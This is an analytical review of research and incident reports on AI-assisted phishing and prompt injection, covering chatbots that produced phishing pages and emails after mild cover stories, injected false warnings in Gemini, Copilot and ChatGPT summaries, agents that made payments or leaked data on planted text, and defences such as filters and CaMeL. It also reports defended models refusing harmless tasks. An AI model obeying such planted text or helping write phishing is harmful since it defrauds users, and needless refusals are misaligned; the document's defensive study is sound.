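In 2023, four commercial chatbots could already do most of the work of a phishing campaign. *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. The chatbots refused requests that stated a criminal purpose, but when the requests looked harmless, they produced working imitations of well-known companies' login pages without a jailbreak. Three people with different amounts of security training did about equally well, though all three were computer science students.

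The researchers checked ten ordinary phishing pages from each model. All ten from GPT-4 and all ten from Claude had every requested function, as did nine from GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight from Bard. The researchers then put 160 of the best AI-made sites online, altered so that they collected nothing, alongside 160 harmless copies of phishing sites designed by people. For up to a week they counted how many of about 80 security tools flagged each site, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The models' pages were apparently no harder to catch than those made by people, so the main benefit to an attacker was needing less time and skill.

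The evidence on emails was weaker. Saha Roy and colleagues created chatbot requests from 2,109 real phishing emails, then measured how closely the resulting emails resembled the originals. Nobody received the new emails, so the scores don't show whether the emails would have fooled anyone.

### Why a login page is hard to refuse

These four models are long out of date, but the difficulty they had with login pages remains. A phishing page has the same parts as an honest login page, including a design, boxes for a name and password, and code that sends what the visitor types to a server. It is criminal because it impersonates a company without permission and sends the password to a thief, but a request for help with the page need not reveal either fact. A model that refused every request for a login page couldn't help web developers build legitimate ones.

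The purpose of an email is hard to judge, as it is with an exploit, but an exploit is at least recognizable as one. Heiding and Lermen (2025) point out in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical in form. Banks, for example, do send warnings about suspicious logins. Even a warning known to be fake can have an honest use, because many employers train their staff with imitation phishing emails, which have to look real.

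Some requests that help with fraud look harmless. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told reporters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages and write believable answers to victims' questions, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. A request to translate a friendly message gives a model no reason to refuse. Under the definitions used here, such a request is neither an injection nor a jailbreak.

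AI website builders, which turn a description into a finished site and often put it online, face a similar problem with login pages. Saha Roy and colleagues had to use a separate hosting company, whereas a builder can both create and host the page. This would help a phisher, but it also gives the builder's owner an advantage over a chatbot company, because the owner can inspect the finished page at its public address and take it down, even if the original request looked innocent.

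An attacker with a copy of an open model has even less need to trick it. Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Paladin* that further training can remove a model's safety training, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any filter around it. Refusals by commercial chatbots therefore limit only the easiest way to produce a phishing email.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their models from refusing too often. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

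### Emails sent to older volunteers

In September 2025 Reuters published a test in which reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and DeepSeek to write phishing emails, then sent emails they produced to readers. Grok wrote one aimed at older people when asked, adding a warning not to use it. The others mostly refused requests that openly mentioned defrauding older people, but complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story. Refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined one request, then complied a few minutes later when a reporter repeated it in a new conversation.

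The reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. For the second half of the test, Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and sent each person one to three of the nine emails. Twelve people clicked on a link, which took them straight to a page explaining the study.

| Chatbot that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
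|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |

The published rate of 11% is the share of people who clicked. The volunteers received 268 emails in all (the counts by chatbot add up to one more), so the share of emails that worked was

$$12 / 268 \approx 4.5\%.$$

This is the better figure to compare with one that Reuters quotes from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their own employees with 5.8% of their test emails in the previous year. The AI-written emails therefore did no better than ordinary tests, although the two groups of recipients were very different. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and got several messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the reporters had also picked their most promising emails.

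The table doesn't reliably show which chatbot is the most dangerous. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of success, a batch of 40 would still draw no clicks about one time in six (0.955⁴⁰ ≈ 0.16). Reuters also warns that the study was not designed to compare the chatbots. Since nobody sent the volunteers emails written by people, the test can't show whether AI made the scam more persuasive.

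Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports a study that compared phishing emails written by AI with emails written by human experts. A custom tool searched for public information about 101 participants and used it to write personalised phishing emails. Fully automated emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as the experts' emails. Emails that AI wrote with some human help reached 56%, and a control group's emails reached 12%. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. That difference is too small to rank the three methods, but the results do suggest that a program could write phishing emails as effective as an expert's without taking up the expert's time.

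Heiding and Lermen also tested refusals separately by sending 40 requests, in four categories, to each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories. The requests in one category mentioned no criminal purpose, such as a request for a message asking a relative for money. Some people need to send such a message for legitimate reasons, so calling every answer a jailbreak probably overstates how often the models broke their rules.

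Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told it about the results. Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, so the refusal rates are out of date. The click rates should stay accurate longer because they also depend on the readers.

There is also some direct evidence of criminal use. In October 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators had used the model to support phishing and help write scripts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links the accounts to known hacking groups and reports that someone apparently sent phishing messages from an address used to register one of the accounts.

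### False warnings in summaries

Attackers deliver phishing messages through indirect injection. They plant text in an email or web page, and when a user asks an assistant to summarise it, the text makes the assistant add a false warning or a fraudulent link to the summary. In a demonstration of fraud, Greshake and colleagues used much the same method to make Bing Chat promise its user a gift card.

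In the best-known case, a researcher showed in July 2025 that an instruction hidden in a Gmail message could make Gemini's summary of the message display a security warning chosen by the attacker. The recipient couldn't see the instruction, so the warning appeared to come from Gemini itself. The researcher reported the flaw to 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses in AI products. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said that it continually updates a collection of known malicious instructions and trains its models not to follow them, and that Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries. Google also said that nobody had yet used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*, though there may have been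 attacks it didn't know about.

Microsoft's Copilot assistant had a similar flaw in 2026. In *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the security company Permiso tested three ways of asking Copilot to summarise an email containing text planted by an attacker. The summary button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, sometimes detected the planted text and refused to continue, but at other times included part of it in the summary. Copilot's chat panel in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's messaging program, was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's addition at the end. A user who thinks of Copilot as one product would have no reason to expect these differences.

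In one test, Copilot also searched the user's recent Teams messages and put some of their contents into the attacker's link, so a click could have sent private information to the attacker. Permiso gives examples but no success rates, and notes that the outcome would depend on the user's permissions and other security controls. Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of Permiso's report in January and finished fixing it on 11 March.

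OpenAI responded differently when Permiso showed in May 2026 that text planted in a web page could make ChatGPT's summary of the page display false account alerts, with links or images supplied by the attacker. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reports that OpenAI marked the first submission "Not Reproducible" and apparently had no fix by the end of the month. But the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published it, according to *ChatGPhish* (2026) by the software vendor CloudEagle.

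Neither company's model had to write anything it would normally refuse to write. Advice to secure an account is often helpful, and a good summary of a real email from a bank should mention any warning in it. The harm comes from not attributing the warning to the sender. A reader who sees "the sender claims there is a problem with your account" can doubt the sender, but a reader who sees the warning as the assistant's own doesn't know it came from the email.

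In July, Microsoft (2026) added a filter to one of its email security products. The filter scans for text aimed at AI assistants and quarantines messages that it classifies as attacks with high confidence. It can stop an email before the assistant reads it, but it doesn't cover web pages.

### Does the assistant's voice persuade?

Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust emails but not summaries of them. This is plausible because the reader of an email can check the sender's address and notice an odd layout, while a summary leaves out most of these clues. The user also asked for the summary, but not for the phishing email. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from asking whether something is safe to asking whether the job is done.

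Li and colleagues tested how well people notice when an AI agent is acting against them. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without knowing that the study was about security. The researchers had manipulated the agents by planting instructions in five of the nine scenarios and by corrupting the agents' memory or tools in the rest. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

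With only a general disclaimer at the start, participants noticed 8.6% of the attacks. A warning beside every answer raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified what had happened. The published group sizes are inconsistent, with roughly 100 people per type of warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The differences between the warnings are therefore less certain than the low rates overall.

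The researchers also report that, under the basic disclaimer, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks, while other users noticed 9.6%. They attribute the difference to misplaced confidence, but a gap that small could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that technical knowledge gave little protection.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested whether people act on bad advice in a smaller experiment, reported in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. Fifteen people set up the security of a Windows computer with help from a chatbot, which gave good advice on the first three tasks and harmful advice on the last two. Eight followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. Participants were more likely to reject advice that conflicted with what they already knew, such as advice to leave the screen unlocked, than advice that matched a common misconception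 about antivirus software.

Lit and colleagues had retrained the model to give bad advice, so there was no prompt injection. The participants also had no internet access to check the advice and were told to base their decisions on it. That would make them more likely to follow it than they might be at home.

Both experiments show that people often miss manipulation by an assistant, but neither tests Permiso's argument directly, because neither included a second group that saw the same false message without the assistant. People might have missed it in an ordinary email too, since more than half of the recipients of personalised phishing emails in Heiding's study fell for them. A direct test would put the same false warning in the original email for half the participants and in an assistant's summary for the other half, then compare how many clicked.

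### Agents that fall for phishing themselves

Once an assistant can answer email for its user, an attacker may not need to fool the user. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested whether email agents would comply with phishing messages that contained no attempt to override their instructions. One message imitated a colleague's routine request for a secret access code. The agents could report or ignore a message, reply to it, click a link, or provide information.

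Researchers first sent six agents phishing emails from public collections, many of them nearly twenty years old. The agents detected every email and complied with none. The researchers then used a program that adapted new emails to each agent's weaknesses. Agents running on Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 missed many of these emails and often complied. The behavior of those running on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. In another evaluation, which covered nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

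Agents running on GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 frequently failed to detect the adapted emails but complied less often. The scoring may explain part of this, because Tan and colleagues counted an email as detected only if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. An agent that wrote back to decline the request would count as having missed the attack. The test recorded only the agents' chosen actions and drafted replies, and no emails were sent.

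A filter that searches for planted instructions would probably find little to flag here, as with the business emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment. The agent has to judge whether the sender should have the information, just as people do when they receive a phishing email.

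## How much harm has been seen outside tests?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments. In 2026 several companies and one academic team also looked for prompt injection in ordinary web pages, emails and the inputs of working AI products. Headlines about their figures often fail to distinguish between the number of planted instructions found, the number of models that obeyed them, and the number of people harmed.

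Suppose that agents able to carry out its instruction read planted page i on aᵢ occasions, and that each agent obeys with probability qᵢ. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$\sum_i a_i q_i.$$

A survey of web pages counts the terms in this sum, and a laboratory test estimates qᵢ. None of the surveys described here measured aᵢ, so nobody can calculate the number of victims from their counts of planted pages.

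### Planted instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the best documented count of instructions planted on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025 by the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches were real injections, since tutorials and code examples contain the same phrases. The injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

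The researchers then added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387. They had searched those engines specifically for injections, so the larger total can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

Few of the instructions looked criminal. The most common kind told a model to return random numbers. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote somebody's reputation. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written four fifths of the instructions on their own sites. Many were also fairly old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

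Google searched Common Crawl too, for its April 2026 post *AI threats in the wild*. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and had people review the results. It found mostly pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI away, and guidance for AI summaries. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks. The number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

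Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew more alarming conclusions in March from the company's monitoring data. It classed 14.2% of the injections it detected as attempts to destroy data, which it rates as critical, its highest level of severity. But Unit 42 bases the rating on the instruction in the text, so a hidden comment with an instruction for an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent could carry it out.

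The surveys also disagree about how many injections are in plain view on the page. Unit 42 found 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 1.5%. A gap that large suggests they sampled different material, and neither survey's percentages should be taken to describe the whole web. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger.

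The most dramatic figure comes from another security company's report, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Between March and May 2026, its detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection because planted text usually arrives inside a web page or document. The report says only that the pattern is consistent with a rise in indirect injection, but the company's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, presents it as "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

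The share of all prompts that are both long and flagged is the share that are long multiplied by the fraction of long prompts that the detector flags. If the first doubled and the second rose two and a half times, the result would be a fivefold rise. Check Point reports that prompts have grown longer as more companies use agents, so part of the increase may come simply from there being more long prompts. Long documents also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Detections count attempts that the product noticed, whether or not they worked.

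### Models that obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions that people actually plant. They took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. People checked all 5,200 results.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed the planted text | Pointed out the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
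|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Overall, the models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. They did so in 3.9% of runs when given only a page's plain text and in 1.1% when given its HTML, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

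These rates are a poor measure of danger, because obeying could mean only switching to German, and the models had no tools to do anything worse. Some injections also failed only because the page was too long for the model to read. Still, the low rates are a reason not to count every planted instruction as a successful attack. Check Point's report cites this survey's total as evidence that injection has moved into "routine use", but most of those instructions were crude and most models ignored them.

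*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by Zscaler, which sells tools for detecting web pages that contain such injections, describes two more serious campaigns. In the first, a fake documentation site for programmers contained hidden text that presented a $3 payment as a routine step in fixing an error. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit. Four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini, made the payment. The test used no real money.

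The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one. No model accepted the fake site when it also had the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web sources as well, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other source.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that these results came from Zscaler's own test environment, although Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

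That caution was missing from at least one retelling. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The summary in its *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is labelled "AI generated" and describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". Zscaler reported no such losses.

Adding up the companies' findings would also count some attackers twice. Unit 42's twelve examples in March included a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes, and in July Zscaler linked the same site to the payment scam.

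### People harmed

None of these web surveys identifies a person who lost money or data because an AI system obeyed instructions planted in a web page. Unit 42's best-known case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in actual use.

Prompt injection has had real victims elsewhere, including the AI company whose automated testing system leaked its keys. Other victims have probably gone unrecorded, because people often don't notice when an assistant manipulates them.

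In email, the intended victim is often still a person. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that nearly all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in real attacks were meant to make AI security tools classify a message as harmless. If that works, an ordinary phishing email reaches the person it targets. By late October, Sublime was also reporting an invoice fraud campaign with injected text aimed at email agents. Sublime sells email security, so it sees many attacks but also benefits from publicising them.

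The harm is much clearer when attackers misuse models directly. Check Point Research (2026) cites a campaign in which one operator used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and run more than 5,000 automated commands. The operator had saved a jailbreak in a file that the coding agent loaded at the start of every session. Because the operator was the agent's own user and the victims were the agencies, this case should not be counted among injection attacks on other people's assistants, even though the saved jailbreak resembles a planted instruction.

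### Tools for sale

Criminals have started to sell tools for indirect injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. The calendar version may be the most troublesome, because some calendars add invitations automatically, and an assistant may then read one before the user accepts or even opens it.

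These advertisements show that sellers expect a market, but not that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF examples, and it has not seen the email technique in regular or large-scale use. Because Proofpoint sells email security, its prediction that attacks will soon increase deserves some caution, and its admission that few have happened so far is more persuasive.

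There is good reason to distrust sellers in this market. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes many forum posts advertising AI tools for crime, but the company's researchers had not confirmed that the tools could do what the sellers claimed. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, shut it down in August 2023, but Rapid7 describes its name as a lasting criminal brand.

### Whether the output is any use

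A jailbroken model that gives poor instructions has broken its rules but hasn't helped the attacker much. StrongREJECT, a benchmark published in 2024, graded the quality of answers as well as whether the model refused, and found that many jailbreaks that seemed to succeed had produced poor answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of quality more exactly. It is hard to check whether dangerous instructions are correct, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. Every jailbreak got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss they call the jailbreak tax.

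If a jailbreak gets an answer with probability s, the model's normal accuracy is a, and the tax takes away a fraction t of that accuracy, the chance of a correct answer is

$$s \times a \times (1 - t).$$

With s = 1, a = 0.9 and t = 0.92, the attacker gets a correct answer only about 7% of the time, although the attack success rate is 100%.

This protection has weakened. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of biology questions. Jailbreaking reduced performance less in more capable models, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it had the most time to think. Performance still fell on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, and the losses looked substantial in a preliminary test with agents.

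Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past the filters that protect the models in normal use, but at least one strong method could, with no meaningful loss of ability. The results cover one company's models and one subject, so jailbreaks may still reduce ability in other models or subjects. But the results make it unwise to assume that a jailbroken model will be incompetent.

The loss of ability probably matters much less for planted text. Following an instruction to add a link or leave out a side effect takes very little skill, so even a large loss would seldom spoil the attack.

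### What attackers could do instead

An injection or jailbreak adds harm only to the extent that it lets an attacker do more than they could without it. Someone who wants malware or a phishing email could instead use an open model with its safety training removed. If that model is nearly as good, getting around a commercial model's refusals adds little harm.

Open models seem to have disappointed criminals as a substitute for commercial ones. According to Check Point's annual report, criminals discuss open models more and more, but those who try running one complain of weaker results, more mistakes and expensive hardware. Most have gone back to commercial models. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims, preferred Chinese commercial services with weak safeguards. Its members discussed running a model on their own machines but admitted that they didn't know how.

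Criminals also put effort into getting access to commercial models. One campaign stole login details for AI services from more than 30,000 exposed files. Refusals by commercial models therefore still hinder attackers, though an attacker can often avoid them by choosing a more permissive service.

This evidence is biased toward misuse of commercial models, which is easier to discover. Check Point notes that the attacker's mistakes or monitoring by the model's provider usually revealed AI's role in an attack. A criminal with a private model has no provider watching. Sophos adds that some criminals may stay off the forums and experiment quietly, and these could well be the more skilled ones.

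Phishing doesn't need a language model. In May 2026 Check Point Research reported an FBI warning about Kali365, a ready-made phishing service that steals access to Microsoft 365 accounts and bypasses the extra login check that many companies rely on. Customers of such a service gain little from persuading a chatbot to write a login page, although some phishing kits now include a jailbroken model.

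The comparison with open models doesn't hold when an attacker targets the victim's own assistant. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a weakness they found while testing the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. This was a demonstration by a company that sells security for AI agents, and the authors describe no attack on a real customer.

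An open model on the attacker's computer could write the same message, perhaps just as well. But even with every safeguard removed, it could not read the customer's transactions or send the message through the bank's app, and the attack is valuable because it does both. The realistic alternative to this kind of attack is to deceive the customer directly, and Proofpoint suspects that this still works too well for most criminals to bother with anything else.

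## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

An attack like the one on Bunq's assistant could fail at several points. The model might ignore an instruction in a payment description, or a filter might catch the phishing message. The bank might limit what the assistant can do after it reads a stranger's text, or require the customer to approve anything important. Each defence works against some harmful outputs but does little about others. The usual drawback is that the system refuses harmless requests or can no longer finish some tasks.

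### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow a ranking of channels like the one that Damianakis and Psounis compiled. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy, with the system message at the top and the results of tools at the bottom. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule about sets of answers. Let B with the subscript i−1 be the answers that all higher-ranked instructions allow, and let C with the subscript i be the answers that satisfy the next instruction down. Then

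$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model follows a lower-priority instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so the model should refuse.

This rule applies when instructions conflict, but some planted text doesn't conflict with any other instruction. If a user asks for a summary of a web page about a drug, the page could contain an instruction to leave out the side effects. The result would still be a summary, so a literal reading of the rule would allow it. OpenAI also classes tool results as untrusted, which should prevent this, but the model then has to recognise which requests in a document the user would not want.

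Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or always including a certain word, while a second model kept writing new messages to make it break the rules. A short program graded the answers, so the model could not score well by fooling a judge. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, with a bounty of usually $510 for each pairing of a model and a type of task. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original.

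The improvement depended heavily on the test. The share of injections the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set, but its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, rose only from 88% to 91%. The model also became slightly worse to talk to, as its share of wins in comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

The training set included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When the researchers left these requests out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. If a company published only the robustness scores, leaving the requests out would look like an improvement.

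Many open models still rank instructions unreliably. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which these models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a sender can override the ranking by claiming expertise.

### Learning what attacks look like

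SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to text containing a planted instruction, so that it prefers the answer that ignores the instruction. It has some independent support from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, where it was the only one of three defences tested that measurably improved security.

The email experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave a less favourable result. SecAlign-70B replied without permission more often than the model it was built from. It also replied more often when the user had authorised it, 99.8% and 99.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% and 97.3% for the original model. SecAlign training had therefore not made the model reluctant to carry out permitted requests.

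The training also made the model worse at reporting injections, and security teams need those reports to learn that they are under attack. In the test with 4,300 conventional injections, which neither model obeyed, the researchers also asked both models to report anything suspicious. The original model flagged 89.8% of the injections, and SecAlign-70B flagged 54.6%.

Other tests showed that the same kind of training can make models refuse too often. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On one exam, a Mistral model with SecAlign training refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. Without the training, it refused fewer than 3% of the questions in either position. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to refuse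 whatever came second. The test is harsh because two unrelated questions look a little like an injection, but people often ask for two things at once.

Adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding other technical words of similar length did not. Accuracy on subjects missing from the defence's training data fell by as much as 40%.

These two faults probably have the same cause. A model that has learned what attacks look like will refuse harmless text that resembles them and obey harmful text that doesn't. Li and Zhao describe planted requests to delete a user's account that were worded as routine testing. The undefended model refused, while the defended one carried out 78% of such attacks. Defended agents also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the undefended model.

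Li and Zhao conclude that developers should consider removing this kind of training from agents and enforcing limits elsewhere. The evidence for adding outside limits is stronger than the evidence for removing the training. Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests that including harmless lookalikes in the training data can prevent much of the damage, although most of its tests were simpler than an agent's work.

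Simply collecting more attacks may not reduce the risk. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

### Filters

A content filter can stop forbidden text regardless of who asked for it or how the request reached the model. Anthropic builds its version, called constitutional classifiers, from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model generates examples of both, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. In the original design, one filter checked the request, and another checked the answer as the model generated it and could stop it partway.

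*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with classifier filters refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

Testers later got past this design by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model answer in coded language. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a filter that reads each answer together with the request that produced it. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the new design in about 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance. If both designs were equally weak, testers would find four weaknesses on average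 in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

The latest version saves money by running a cheap check of the model's internal activity on every exchange and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

The filter flags only one exchange in 2,000 on average, but the disruption probably falls on a few people. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry and all the flagged exchanges came from those conversations, the filter would stop one chemistry conversation in 20, including some from students and working chemists.

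The human attackers in both studies sought information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a fairly clear target for a filter. Malware and phishing pages are harder for a filter to judge because they resemble legitimate work, and a plausible false summary may not mention any subject the filter forbids.

Some filters look for planted instructions instead of forbidden content. Harmless text often contains instructions too, and a detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block it. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grammar checker that returns advice to simplify complex sentences. Their detector compares the text with the user's task and flags only instructions that conflict with it. If the task is to summarize a document, a planted request to leave out a side effect might still look compatible with it.

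Blocking too much can make an agent useless. In tests reported by *AgentVisor* (2026), one detector stopped most direct attacks, but the agent could complete almost none of its legitimate tasks. With another detector, the agent completed about 15% of them during indirect attacks. *AgentVisor* proposes a rival defence, so independent tests of these detectors would be more convincing.

Lists of known attack phrases are cheaper but easy to get around. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

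### Limits on what untrusted text can affect

David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgement. One rule is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more power than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't control.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep the tools available by separating planning from reading. Suppose a user wants to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program. Software also tracks where each piece of data came from and can block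 a step that breaks a policy, such as sending private data to someone not allowed to see it.

The hidden instruction can still change the summary, because the second model has to read the notes. So the colleague could receive a false account of the meeting even though CaMeL worked as designed.

The design is very effective against harmful actions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on teams of agents running on five models, and the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, including GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5's rate was already zero without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that a stronger attacker might still succeed against it.

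CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program before seeing any of the data, which tends to be harder for weaker models. According to *AgentSys* (2026), no attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with CaMeL, but the model completed 30.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 63.5% without CaMeL.

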